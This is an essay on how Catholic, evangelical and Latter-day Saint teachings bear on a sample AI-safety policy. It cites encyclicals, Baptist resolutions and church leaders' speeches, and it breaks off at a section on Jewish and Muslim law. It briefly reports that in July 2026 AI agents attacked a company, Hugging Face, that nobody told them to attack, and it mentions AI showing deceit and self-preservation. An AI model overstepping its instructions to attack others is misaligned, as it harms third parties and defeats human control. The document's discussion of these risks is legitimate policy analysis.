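The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, moves from doctrine to a request for regulation. It states in paragraph 39 that only a human being, not a machine, is a moral agent who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Paragraph 44 adds that, since a machine cannot bear responsibility, people must be able to tell which human does, which is hard when nobody can trace how a neural network reached its answer. Paragraph 46 calls for regulation that keeps every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and for the consequences.

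Catholics have more room to disagree at each step from doctrine to law. The doctrine about moral agency is settled teaching. The requirement in paragraph 46 follows fairly directly from it, but dozens of different laws could satisfy that requirement, and choosing among them takes practical judgment. John Paul II wrote in 1991 that the Church has no models to present, and the Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in 1990 that documents on practical matters may have deficiencies. If a campaign asks a priest to sign something, he can therefore say that the Church teaches human responsibility for machines, but not that its teaching requires a particular bill.

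### The five principles

In paragraph 109 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo applies five principles to AI: the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity, solidarity and social justice. All five predate computers, and each leads to a different question about an AI system.

The Vatican offices, following the Second Vatican Council, define the common good as the sum of social conditions that let people, as groups and as individuals, reach their fulfillment more easily. This is different from the greatest total benefit. An executive who says that new medicines will outweigh lost jobs is adding up gains and losses. On the Catholic definition, the medicines count in AI's favor, but society still owes the people who lost those jobs the conditions for a decent life.

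According to the universal destination of goods, God meant the goods of the earth for everyone. Private property is legitimate, but owners have duties to people who own nothing. In 1991 John Paul II extended the idea to know-how, technology and skill, which he thought had become as important as land. It extends easily to AI models and the data and computing power behind them. The Vatican offices worry in paragraph 53 that a few companies control the main applications. But the principle does not fit the sample policy well. If a developer published its most capable model so that everyone could share in it, attackers would get it too. The principle fits better with cheap access for poor countries or a public share of the profits, but the sample policy includes neither.

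Pius XI gave subsidiarity its classic form in 1931, when he wrote that a larger body acts unjustly if it takes over what a smaller one can do for itself. The larger body also has a duty to help when smaller ones can't manage, which people who dislike government often leave out. Parents can decide whether a nine-year-old gets a chatbot, but no family, parish or town can test whether a new model would help somebody make a biological weapon, so that job belongs to a national or international body. The principle doesn't settle whether Congress should override state AI laws, because people can reasonably disagree about which level of government can do the job. The principle also applies to companies. A firm whose model answers questions about marriage and death for hundreds of millions of people is a very large body doing something that families and congregations used to do.

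John Paul II described solidarity in 1987 as a firm determination to work for the good of all, as opposed to vague pity for people far away. It draws attention to people AI's users never see, such as the workers who sustain the systems and the communities that live with the demand for water and energy. In his speech at the launch, which appears in full in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo called for designers and the people their systems affect, and for richer and poorer countries, to build the future together.

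Social justice concerns whether institutions let people obtain what is due to them. Leo said he had heard of algorithms that block access to healthcare, employment and security because of prejudiced data. A kind caseworker can't fix that alone, since other caseworkers' claimants may face the same software. The Vatican offices add, in a passage on social scoring, that nobody should use a person's past behavior to deny them the chance to change. That would rule out some accurate systems, because a system can be right about most people with a certain record and still shut out those who have reformed.

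### Responsibility, pace and alignment

In paragraph 105, one of the passages closest to legislation, Leo asks for responsibility at every stage. For the woman whose housing support the software refused, the companies that made the software, the agency that bought it and the caseworker who passed on the answer would all be responsible. The Vatican offices had already written that responsibility starts with developers but extends to users, who answer for the power they delegate. Sharing responsibility is fairer than blaming only the person closest to the victim, but a company with good lawyers can use it to argue that its own share was tiny. A law would have to specify who pays the claimant first and let the firms divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

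In paragraph 106 Leo treats a slower pace as a form of care. This changes the usual argument, in which people who want to slow down look afraid of progress and people who want speed can point to patients waiting for cures. A hospital that tests a drug before giving it to everyone is caring for its patients, even though some would have benefited from getting it sooner. The 2025 note gives a reason for patience: people can't always predict the effects of a use of AI at the start, and society should respond as they become clear. Society has no time to respond if a new generation of systems arrives before anyone has understood the last one. But a government can't work out from the idea of care alone how long to wait or which developers should wait, and a delay that helps only a rival company is hard to describe as care.

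Paragraph 107 is about alignment, the engineers' term for making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend. Leo objects that alignment is not enough if only a few people decide what those values are. His objection would hold even if a company built a system that never deceived anyone, never resisted correction and did exactly what the company wanted. Such a system would reassure someone who feared only loss of control, but a few people would still be choosing values for everyone else.

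Many AI safety researchers would say that he has the order wrong. They would argue that nobody can yet reliably give a very capable system any chosen set of values, so the question of whose values to use can wait. That is a fair point about research priorities, but he concedes that alignment is necessary when he calls it "not enough", and companies are already choosing values for their current models. It is harder to say who should decide instead. A worldwide vote wouldn't satisfy a Catholic either, since John Paul II denied that majorities determine moral truth. The paragraph works better as an argument against leaving the choice to a few companies than as a guide to what should replace them. It also exposes a gap in the sample policy, which requires that somebody be able to control the most capable AI but doesn't specify who.

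### What "disarming" means

Leo's most striking demand, in paragraph 110, is to "disarm" AI. He told the launch audience that he chose a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He explained disarming AI as freeing it from ways of thinking that make it a tool of "domination, exclusion and death". That covers both weapons and algorithms that keep sick people from treatment.

Leo did not ask people to give up AI. After saying "Disarming, however, is not enough," he talked about building and asked people not to fear AI. He made the same point by comparing AI with nuclear technology. The Church campaigns against nuclear weapons, but Leo said nuclear energy should serve everyone. The analogy is loose, since a reactor and a warhead are different objects, while a single AI model can help develop both a vaccine and a pathogen. Still, it suggests that he wants public control over the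 technology and an end to some uses of it.

The call for disarmament is most specific about actual weapons. The Vatican offices repeat Pope Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention. They don't call for a similar ban on superintelligence, and Leo didn't mention superintelligence in his speech, so a campaign would have no basis for saying that the Pope wants to ban it.

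### Babel and Nehemiah

Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis 11, people who speak one language start building a city with a tower meant to reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them. In the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to a ruined Jerusalem and persuades its discouraged people to rebuild the walls. Chapter 3 is largely a list of who repaired which stretch, including goldsmiths, perfume makers and a man working with his daughters. Many repaired the section in front of their own houses.

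The stories of Babel and Nehemiah both involve ambitious construction, so neither gives a reason to reject technology. They differ in who takes part and what the work is for. Nehemiah's list illustrates subsidiarity well, because each household does the part it knows while somebody coordinates the whole. Babel has one plan and one language, which makes it a fair image for a few companies setting the values of everybody's machines. It is a weaker image for loss of control, since the builders never lose control of the tower and God steps in because they are succeeding. A preacher worried about runaway AI would do better with the idols in paragraphs 105 and 106 of the 2025 note, where people make a thing, treat it as greater than themselves and end up enslaved to their own work.

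Parts of the Nehemiah story are awkward. Nehemiah tells his opponents that they have no share in Jerusalem, and he later drives out foreigners and beats men who married foreign wives. Leo seems to have seen the problem, since he told his audience that the image of walls does not justify closures or divisions. Nehemiah also finishes the wall in 52 days, so the story does not support arguments for a slower pace. It is more useful on debt. During the work, Nehemiah makes the rich return the fields and houses they have taken from their poorer neighbors, because he won't let them profit from the builders.

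### What the encyclical added

Commonweal observed that press coverage of *Antiqua et Nova* concentrated on its calls for oversight and regulation, while much of the text reflects on what a human being is. The document argues that intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships and the search for truth, and that AI imitates only some of what intelligence produces. On artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, it mostly reports other people's hopes and fears. It says that the idea of an "existential risk" to humanity deserves serious attention, but that misuse by malicious people is the more immediate concern.

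That ranking was reasonable in January 2025, but it looks less secure after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The warning in paragraph 45 has held up better. The offices write there that as models learn more independently, people may become less able to control them.

The encyclical has greater authority than the note because a pope teaches in his own name in an encyclical, whereas two Vatican departments wrote the note and Pope Francis approved it. *Magnifica Humanitas* also makes AI part of the Church's social doctrine. The note has a passage on the power of a few companies, but Leo makes power a central subject. The demand for a slower pace, the criticism of alignment by a few and the word "disarm" all come from him. A parish group could read the note to learn what the Church thinks AI is and the encyclical to learn what it thinks people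 should do about it.

### The sample policy in Catholic terms

A Catholic version of the sample policy might read:

> A machine cannot answer for what it does, so people must. Those who make the most powerful AI should let others examine it, report when it goes seriously wrong, and name who will answer for the harm. They should not build AI that no one can control, because God gave people the care of the world, and we may not hand that care to something we cannot call back.

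The text supports these clauses unevenly.

| Clause | Support in the Catholic texts | Silent, or asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| Admit outside testers | Indirect: the Vatican offices ask for transparent, secure and robust systems, and Leo's speech includes a call for public control of great technical powers | Silent on testers as such. The passage on alignment raises the question of who picks them |
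| Report serious incidents | Weak: the 2025 note includes the remark that results may become evident only in the medium or long term | Silent on reporting in its passages on accountability |
| Name who answers for harm | Strong: paragraph 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas* and paragraphs 44 and 46 of the note | Asks for more: responsibility at every stage, including the agencies and employers that use AI |
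| Do not build what nobody can control | Partial: warnings about shrinking human control, existential risk and idolatry | No ban on superintelligence. A ban on the use of autonomous weapons, which the clause doesn't mention |

The third clause needs almost no change for a Catholic audience. The first two need an honest connecting sentence, such as "we think outside testing is a good way to make responsibility real". The fourth depends on an argument the advocate has to make openly. Leo also asks for much that the policy lacks, including justice in hiring and healthcare and a fair deal for poorer countries. A bishop could endorse all four clauses and still point out that they omit most of what the encyclical is about.

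### From Rome to Washington

The US bishops began applying this teaching before the encyclical, in their 2025 letter to Congress, and moved faster after it. They used three kinds of influence: a task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú, visits to Capitol Hill in September and investment rules in November.

Bishops can tell members of Congress that refusing someone a job without explanation is an injustice, without being needed to design an audit. Cantú's admission that bishops don't know much about technology is consistent with Pope Leo's speech, in which he said that the Church has no technical answers and doesn't want to displace experts. Company experts gave the September briefing, so a task force that wants its own view will also need advisers whom the industry doesn't pay, including people who can explain what the July attack involved.

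The investment rules include a dignity test, and the third clause of the sample policy would make a good screening question for it. A fund manager can find out whether a company accepts liability for its systems, but few could say whether it respects the image of God. The manager could also ask about testing and incident reports. The direct financial effect will probably be small because the rules govern the conference's own money and each bishop remains responsible for his diocese's funds, though other Catholic institutions may follow the conference's example. Refusing to buy shares also gives up the shareholder's vote, so an investor who wants a company to change may do better to hold some shares and file resolutions.

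### Catholic and official objections

Catholics have long argued with social encyclicals. When John XXIII published *Mater et Magistra* ("Mother and Teacher") in 1961, *National Review*, a conservative magazine with a Catholic editor, greeted it with the joke "Mater sí, Magistra no." Catholics who favor free markets still argue, more seriously, that a pope has authority over faith and morals but no special knowledge of industries. On AI, this objection has some force against calls for a specific pace of development or a specific regulator. It has much less force against the demand that someone answer for harm, because responsibility is a moral question. With his disclaimer about technical answers, Leo concedes most of what a fair critic would want.

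A related objection concerns the poor. If AI brings cheap medicine and teaching to places that lack doctors and teachers, people in rich countries who slow it down make the poor wait longer for that help. The Vatican offices accept the premise, since they praise technology as a remedy for countless evils and say that AI could help bring development to whole nations. A defender of the encyclical can answer that the pace of frontier development and access for the poor are separate matters. Existing systems could provide most of the benefits a village clinic needs, and companies choose where to sell them. That answer is weaker for diseases nobody can yet treat, where a more capable system might save lives, and an honest advocate should admit that slowing AI could delay those treatments.

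Government officials mostly raise competition with China. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Three months later he told the *New York Times* that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. He also worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up under Chinese-controlled AI. He made these remarks before Leo's encyclical. Together they amount to a position that many Catholic politicians could hold, in which the Church forms consciences while the state keeps developing AI.

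The word "disarm" raises this objection because nobody wants to disarm alone. Catholic teaching on nuclear weapons has an answer. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII asked all sides to reduce their arms at the same time, under an effective system of mutual control. For AI, that would mean an agreement between the United States and China that each could verify. The sample policy's outside testers would be a modest start on the necessary inspections. How well inspectors could verify such an agreement is an open technical question, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. Until somebody solves that problem, the China objection remains a good reason not to stop unilaterally.

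## Stating the case to evangelical, Latter-day Saint and other Christians

An advocate seeking Catholic support can start from an encyclical and cite it by paragraph. Evangelicals have no document with comparable authority. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a strong central leadership, but its fullest statements on AI are the speeches of one apostle. Before quoting a statement to either audience, an advocate needs to know who is committed to it.

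### Whose word counts

Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves and once a year send voting delegates, called messengers, to a convention that passes resolutions. Wingfield (2026), in *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics*, explains that a committee considers proposals from messengers and can also write its own. Messengers may amend or delete any resolution at the meeting. Baptist Press reports that in 2026 the committee received more than 40 proposals and used 18 of them to write the 11 resolutions that the messengers adopted.

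A Southern Baptist resolution records the views of the messengers at one meeting and binds no congregation or pastor. The 2023 AI resolution matters more in Washington, because it also guides the denomination's lobbyists at the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), according to Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*. The ERLC had published its own statement of principles on AI in 2019. When critics called that statement too narrow, the ERLC answered that it had never claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

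The National Association of Evangelicals is an alliance of denominations, churches and charities that does not include the Southern Baptist Convention. Its president can lobby Congress for its members but can't instruct them. Many other evangelicals attend independent churches where nobody outranks the pastor. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina preacher who warned that "AI wants to be God", has a congregation of about 150. He told a Mint columnist that the anxiety he hears about AI is the greatest he has encountered in roughly 50 years of preaching. For churches like his, an hour with the pastor is probably more useful than an association's endorsement.

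Latter-day Saints are the most centralized of these groups. A First Presidency of three and a Quorum of the Twelve Apostles lead the church, and members regard all of them as prophets. Gerrit W. Gong is one of the Twelve, so members will take his speeches on AI seriously. But the church's newsroom explained in 2007 that a single statement by a single leader often represents a personal, though well-considered, opinion. An advocate can write "Elder Gong has asked for this" but should not write "the Church teaches this".

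Presbyterians, Methodists, Episcopalians and other mainline Protestants decide such questions through elected assemblies, and most are still working out their positions on AI. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit in August 2026. According to Episcopal News Service, the National Council of Churches plans to agree on "guidance and guardrails" at its gathering in early 2027, so an advocate could still influence the drafting.

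### What the main texts ask for

In the Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, messengers reason from creation to politics. The messengers argue that people make technology with abilities God gave them and, as the only moral agents, are solely responsible for it. They hold that the Fall, the entry of sin into the world in Genesis 3, has damaged all of creation, including the development of AI, and that companies often build only for profit, to the detriment of human dignity. The denomination's confession of faith obliges Christians to bring industry and government under "the principles of righteousness, truth, and brotherly love". The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) described the resolution as the first definitive statement on AI ethics by a national denomination, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers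 adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023).

On that basis, the messengers called on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. They endorsed regulation but named no law, agency or test. They also chose an attitude of "eschatological hope" (hope that rests on what God has promised for the end of history) over uncritical embrace or fearful rejection.

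Alabama Baptists came much closer to the sample policy in November 2026. The text is in Yaffee (2026), *‘No machine bears the image of God’*. Messengers at their state convention urged elected leaders and AI developers to make sure that development does not outpace people's ability to "understand, test, and govern these systems". They praised the state's governor, attorney general and legislature for protecting minors, and told officials to seek advice from pastors, parents and theologians. A legislator could reasonably quote the text in favor of outside testing, although the messengers didn't specify who should do the tests or what should happen after a failed one.

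The letter that evangelical leaders sent to President Trump in May 2025 has almost the opposite strengths. Its text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) page, where other Christian leaders can add their names. The signatories said that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, that America must win the race and that there was no alternative. But they rejected victory "at any cost". They wanted AI tools that help cure diseases, not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That is nearly the wording of the sample policy's fourth clause, but the other three clauses are missing. They asked for an advisory council, or an existing agency, that would include people of faith and ethicists without commercial motives.

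Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the institute's representatives passed the letter to journalists. Johnnie Moore, one of its two lead signatories, runs a public relations firm and served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. The other, Samuel Rodriguez, spoke at Trump's first inauguration. They wrote for Trump alone, telling him that "Divine Providence" had made him the world's leader and that God had placed him there "for such a time as this". The phrase comes from Esther 4:14, where Mordecai says it to a queen who must risk her life by petitioning a king. In that story the signatories would be Esther and Trump would be the king. The letter contains little other scripture and doesn't mention the image of God, so a pastor who wants to preach on AI will find more in the Baptist resolutions.

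The letter depends on a distinction between a tool and an autonomous machine. Ted Peters, a theologian who signed it, emphasizes the word "tool" in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) and reads the letter as a request for government guardrails to stop a "Frankenstein monster", which is more than the signatories asked for. The distinction has also become harder to apply, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were products that companies sell as tools, running in large numbers on a long task. A drafter who reuses the sentence should emphasize "nobody knows how to control" more than "autonomous", because outsiders can test that claim.

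The National Association of Evangelicals issued its policy statement in October 2026, after more than a year of lobbying on particular bills. In 2025 it urged congressional leaders to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The association welcomed a law that makes platforms remove sexually explicit images posted without the subject's consent. It also joined other faith groups in asking for limits on chatbots that encourage self-harm or addiction. Its president, Walter Kim, made the wider case in a Wall Street Journal column, excerpted in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026). He argued that a "pro-human worldview" will not arise by itself and that people "must shape AI before it shapes us".

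A federal bill with all four clauses of the sample policy could still lose the association's support if it overrode state laws on children and chatbots. The sample policy doesn't specify whether it would override those laws, and an evangelical lobbyist would probably ask about that first.

Gong's Athens speech, *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility* (2026), covers more ground than the others. He says that society must "determine accountability for AI and AI agents" and that nobody needs to be an automotive engineer to want seat belts. He warns that AI concentrates information, technology and capital, and that concentrated power infringes freedom. He trusts neither profit-seeking companies nor politically motivated governments to set AI's moral direction. His main proposal is a public benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for how AI systems reason about morality and portray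 believers. Researchers at several religious universities are building one.

He went further in Salt Lake City in October. According to Church News, he cited the July attack as a reminder of why moral direction matters and warned about AI that improves itself, because its reasoning could improve while its moral grounding stayed weak. He asked for stronger frameworks to limit AI that shows deceit, self-preservation or a will to power.

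| Clause of the sample policy | Southern Baptists, 2023 | Alabama Baptists, 2026 | Letter to Trump, 2025 | Gong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit outside testers | No | Close: development must not outrun people's ability to test | No | Partly: public benchmarks, mainly for moral reasoning and treatment of religion |
| Report serious incidents | No, though users should be honest and transparent | Only a general call for transparency | No | Only transparency in general |
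| Name who answers for harm | In principle: only people bear moral responsibility | In principle: no machine can have moral responsibility | No | In principle: society must settle accountability for AI agents |
| Do not build what nobody can control | No | Partly, through pace | Yes, nearly word for word | Partly: limits on AI that seeks power or its own survival |

Nobody in the table asks for incident reporting. It is the least controversial of the four clauses, so the omission probably reflects who drafted these texts and what they knew about AI companies.

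### Five arguments from Scripture

The argument from stewardship gives the sample policy the most support. In Genesis 1:28 God gives people dominion over the earth, but in Psalm 24:1 the earth still belongs to God. People therefore manage property that isn't theirs, and they may not give it away. The ERLC's 2019 statement applies this to machines. According to Christianity Today, it denies that any technology should usurp the dominion God entrusted "solely to humanity" and that people can cede their moral accountability to AI. This supports the third and fourth clauses. An AI company could reply that building powerful tools is itself an exercise of dominion. That reply works for systems the company can correct, but whether a particular system can be corrected is an engineering question that scripture can't settle.

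The doctrine of sin gives evangelicals a reason to support outside testing of AI models that most secular advocates would not think of. If the Fall has affected everyone, developers who sincerely believe their models are safe may be deceiving themselves. Proverbs 18:17 says that the first person to state a case seems right until someone else examines it. Conservatives who distrust Washington will rightly point out that inspectors are sinners too. A policy with several competing testers and public reports answers this objection better than one with a single federal office.

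Idolatry is the most familiar theme in sermons on AI, but it is the least useful one for legislation. Isaiah 44 mocks a man who burns half a log to cook his dinner and bows down to the other half. The Alabama messengers drew the same lesson when they affirmed that people should not trust AI as a replacement for God or human wisdom. A pastor can use this theme to ask members what they confide to a chatbot. But Congress can't outlaw idolatry, and an advocate who dwells on it shifts blame from AI companies to users. The theme could support a ban on marketing AI as a spiritual authority, but the sample policy doesn't include one.

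Evangelicals also think of work as a calling. In Genesis 2:15, God puts Adam in the garden to work it before the Fall, so work is not a punishment. Martin Luther taught that a shoemaker or a maid serves God and neighbor in an ordinary job. The messengers of 2023 insisted that a person's value does not depend on what that person contributes. Together these ideas support a careful objection to mass unemployment, which is that people who lose their jobs lose a way of serving others, though they keep their full worth. Chris Goswami, founder of Britain's AI Christian Partnership, said in Christian Today's *‘We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit’* that helping people whose jobs AI disrupts may be the biggest pastoral task of the next two to five years. He expects new jobs to appear eventually, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. The sample policy does nothing for people who lose their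 jobs, so this argument belongs with a different bill.

Ezekiel 33 describes a watchman's duty to warn of an approaching army. If he blows the trumpet, people who ignore it are responsible for their own deaths, but if he stays silent, God holds him responsible for theirs. The part of the policy this fits best is incident reporting, because a company's own staff are usually the first to see that a system has done something dangerous. The passage applies to the July attack, but it fits less well with forecasts, such as a 10 percent estimate of human extinction, because the watchman reports an army he has already seen. He also has no power to make anyone act, so a Christian can get a duty of disclosure from Ezekiel but would need the stewardship argument, or another one, to get a prohibition.

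Many Christians doubt the companies that warn about AI. Gavin Merrifield, who runs the British group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* that he is "a little cynical" about companies that start calling for caution just as their share prices look shaky. Russell Moore, who once led the ERLC, took the warnings more seriously in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026). A company's motives matter much less once outside testers can check its claims for themselves.

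### End-times readings and Peter Thiel's argument

Many American evangelicals read the Book of Revelation as a forecast. In the most popular version, God takes believers up to heaven (the rapture), a world ruler called the Antichrist presides over a period of suffering, and then Christ returns. Other Christians, including most Lutherans and Presbyterians and many Baptists, think the book is mainly about the Roman Empire or about struggles that recur in every age. Readers who expect a literal fulfillment can easily find AI in chapter 13, where an image of a beast speaks and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. Hutchinson's sermon linked AI's surveillance powers to the apocalypse in Revelation, Mint reports.

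The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, uses the same material to argue against regulation. He set out the argument in interviews and in a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025. Reduced to its steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst outcome in politics is a world government with total power, and the Bible foretells a ruler of that kind.
2. Such a ruler would gain power by promising safety to people who are terrified of catastrophe.
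3. People who keep warning about AI and ask for worldwide controls spread that terror and help to build that government.
4. Christians should therefore resist the controls and keep technology moving.

According to Peters's short summary, Thiel wants technology to advance rapidly, but he recognizes the dangers and fears that he might unintentionally help the Antichrist. He is looking for a way to avoid both destruction and tyranny, and he thinks most people in the AI debate worry about only one of them.

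Christians can dispute the prophecy. The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John, whose author writes that many antichrists have already come and identifies them by their denial of Christ (1 John 2:18-22). The idea of a single future tyrant comes from combining those letters with Paul's "man of lawlessness" and the beast in Revelation. That combination is very old, but a Christian may reject it. The underlying political fear of a world state doesn't depend on the prophecy, since many atheists share that fear.

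Thiel bases his claim that the tyrant will promise safety on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where people say "peace and safety" just before destruction takes them by surprise. Paul is warning people who think nothing will happen, and his warning fits officials who call the danger a hoax at least as well as it fits people who raise the alarm.

The argument that AI rules lead to world government is weak for most of the sample policy. An American law that lets testers into a laboratory, or requires a company to name who pays for harm, creates no international authority. The argument is stronger for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which some advocates want. In Britain, 70 members of the two houses of Parliament have asked the prime minister to work toward an international agreement on such a ban. States already let foreign inspectors check chemical weapons plants without giving up their sovereignty,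 but AI is harder to inspect. Enforcing a ban could require close monitoring of the world's computers, and Christians who worry about that have a sound reason.

The conclusion also assumes that speed leads away from tyranny. Gong worries instead that AI itself is concentrating power in a few hands. A ruler who wanted to control all buying and selling, as in Revelation 13, would need something very like modern AI. Ross Douthat, a Catholic columnist at the New York Times, suggested to Thiel in 2025 that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel's own companies build. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that. His argument gives Christians a reason to examine any proposal for global control closely, but no way to tell from the prophecy whether a particular rule goes too far.

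### Innovation as a Christian duty

The other Christian argument for speed is more ordinary and harder to answer. In January 2026, Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur who describes himself as a Christian, published an essay on why Boston had declined as a technology center. Mother Jones (2026) reports his view that the city's overtaxation and overregulation stemmed from its elites' growing unease with rapid technological change. He warned that the whole industry would decline in the same way unless somebody could explain "why innovation is a moral imperative". In his view, technology needs an apologetic, the Christian term for a reasoned defense of the faith to people who don't share it.

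The magazine, which is hostile to the project, counts Thiel, Katherine Boyle of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril among those trying to provide one. By its account, they believe that progress is a moral good in itself and that Christians are obliged to embrace technology. It compares this to the prosperity gospel, the teaching that faith brings wealth. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, told the magazine that such people are "trying to imbue wealth with meaning". Some of them may have that motive, but it wouldn't make their argument wrong, and these investors are no more self-interested than an AI company that asks for a slowdown.

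There is a good scriptural case for a duty to innovate. Christians must love their neighbors, which includes healing and feeding them, and technology has healed and fed more people than private charity could. According to James 4:17, it is a sin to know the good one ought to do and not do it. In the parable of the talents (Matthew 25:14-30), a master leaves money with three servants and condemns the one who buried his share out of fear. If AI could find a cure five years sooner, people who delay it out of fear look much like that servant.

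The circumstances of poorer churches also matter to the case. The theologian Michael DeLashmutt accepts that North Atlantic fears about AI are justified, but he argues in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (2026) that resistance can also be a luxury, citing institutions with fewer inherited resources. A seminary with a large endowment and a full library loses little by turning down an AI tutor.

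Most of this is true, and the sample policy conflicts with less of it than the policy's opponents suggest. The duty is to relieve suffering, and only some AI development does that, while some makes scams more convincing. The parable is also about accountability, since the master returns and settles accounts with each servant. The two good servants risked money their master had given them to invest, whereas a developer of an uncontrollable system risks the lives of people who never entrusted it with anything. Outside testing, incident reports and named responsibility are all compatible with a duty to innovate, provided they don't cause long delays. Following the fourth clause, however, could delay cures, and a Christian who supports it should openly accept that.

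### The sample policy in two Christian vocabularies

A version for Southern Baptists could go like this:

> God gave people dominion over his creation, and we will answer to him for what we make. Because sin touches all our work, those who build the most powerful AI should let others examine it (Proverbs 18:17), tell the truth when it causes serious harm or nearly does (Proverbs 28:13), and say who will repair the harm. They should not build what no one can control, because dominion is a trust from God that we may not hand to a machine.

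The policy is the same, but the case for outside testing now rests on sin instead of expertise, and the case for incident reporting rests on confession. The references matter because messengers will ask where the argument comes from. Southern Baptist leaders have already accepted a similar rule for themselves. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) tells ministers to discuss any use of AI openly with their churches, and warns that a practice a minister has to hide may damage his integrity. A pastor who follows that advice has good reason to expect as much openness from the company that made the software.

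Latter-day Saints put agency at the center. They believe that God gave people the power to choose and will judge them by their choices, and they read the Book of Mormon and the Doctrine and Covenants as scripture alongside the Bible. A version for them might be:

> God made his children free "to act for themselves and not to be acted upon" (2 Nephi 2:26), and he makes each of us accountable as a steward (Doctrine and Covenants 104:13). Those who make the most powerful AI should let others test it, report its serious failures, and say who will repair the harm. They should not build AI that no one can control, because people would then be acted upon by something that answers to nobody.

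Doctrine and Covenants 121:39, where Joseph Smith writes that almost everyone who gets a little authority begins to misuse it, would support outside testing as well as any verse in the Bible. An advocate should expect a serious objection from listeners who know Gong's speeches, because the sample policy consists entirely of rules. Gong holds that "do" and "do not" guardrails cannot by themselves make AI good, and that AI systems need "reasons—not only rules". An honest advocate would present the policy as the guardrail half of what he wants and admit that nothing in it gives an AI system a moral compass.

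When Gong says he wants to preserve the "human ability to pause", he means that people should stop and reflect before they act. He illustrates it with the quiz champion Ken Jennings, who said that he could hesitate and the computer that beat him could not. The phrase could be mistaken for a demand for an off switch, but quoting it in support of a shutdown requirement would attribute to an apostle something he didn't say.

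The two versions should also stay separate, because many Southern Baptists don't regard Latter-day Saints as Christians, and a verse from Joseph Smith would end the discussion in most Baptist churches. Leaders of the two groups can sign the same policy if the text leaves the reasons to each group.

### Why apocalyptic warnings can backfire

Fear of AI doesn't always turn into support for limits, even in churches that preach on Revelation, which advocates worried about loss of control may see as natural allies. According to Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*, about seven in ten of the 1,039 evangelicals in one survey thought AI dangerous. Hutchinson connects AI with the end times but still agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down. He said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", though he is troubled for people who aren't ready.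 To someone who believes prophecy has already fixed what will happen, converting one's neighbors makes sense and a bill on outside testing seems irrelevant.

Talk of human extinction raises a different difficulty. The messengers of 2023 confessed that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way" and that no technology can usurp his power. The Brentwood drafters added that nothing people create will surprise God. The Alabama messengers affirmed that AI is "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty". The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* reports that the 2019 statement opens by saying Christians "must not fear the future". An advocate who tells a Baptist audience that AI may kill everyone is asking them to doubt something they have confessed, and they are likely to reject the rest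 of the message too.

Failed predictions have also made churches wary. The Baptist preacher William Miller expected Christ's return in 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced the rapture for May 2011. Deuteronomy 18:22 tells Israel not to fear a prophet whose prediction fails. Anyone who ties AI to a prophetic date invites the same judgment, and a failed prediction would discredit the policy along with the prophecy. Thiel's lectures show a further risk. Once campaigners cast AI as the Antichrist, as at least one website has done, their opponents can cast regulators in the same role, and evidence cannot settle the dispute.

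Christian audiences are more receptive to smaller claims about AI risk. John Wyatt of the AI Christian Partnership told Evangelicals Now that human extinction "seems overblown", but he has little doubt that increasingly powerful agents can do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. That risk is enough to justify all four clauses. Focusing on it also avoids a dispute about providence, since Christians who trust that God governs history still lock their doors and buy insurance. In Nehemiah 4:9, when enemies threaten the half-built wall, the people of Jerusalem pray to God and post a guard day and night.

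## Stating the case in Jewish and Muslim terms

Baptists and Latter-day Saints argue about AI mainly from scripture and doctrine. Jews and Muslims do too, but they also have many centuries of case law on who pays when something a person owns, builds or lets loose hurts somebody else. This case law is part of *halakha*, or Jewish law, and *fiqh*, the Muslim practice of deriving rulings from the Qur'an and the Prophet's example. The old jurists wrote about oxen, wells and hired workers, but they asked much the same questions that lawmakers now ask about AI: whether the owner had any warning, whether a careful person would have foreseen the harm, and whether somebody can escape blame by blaming an intermediary.

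### Oxen, roofs and golems

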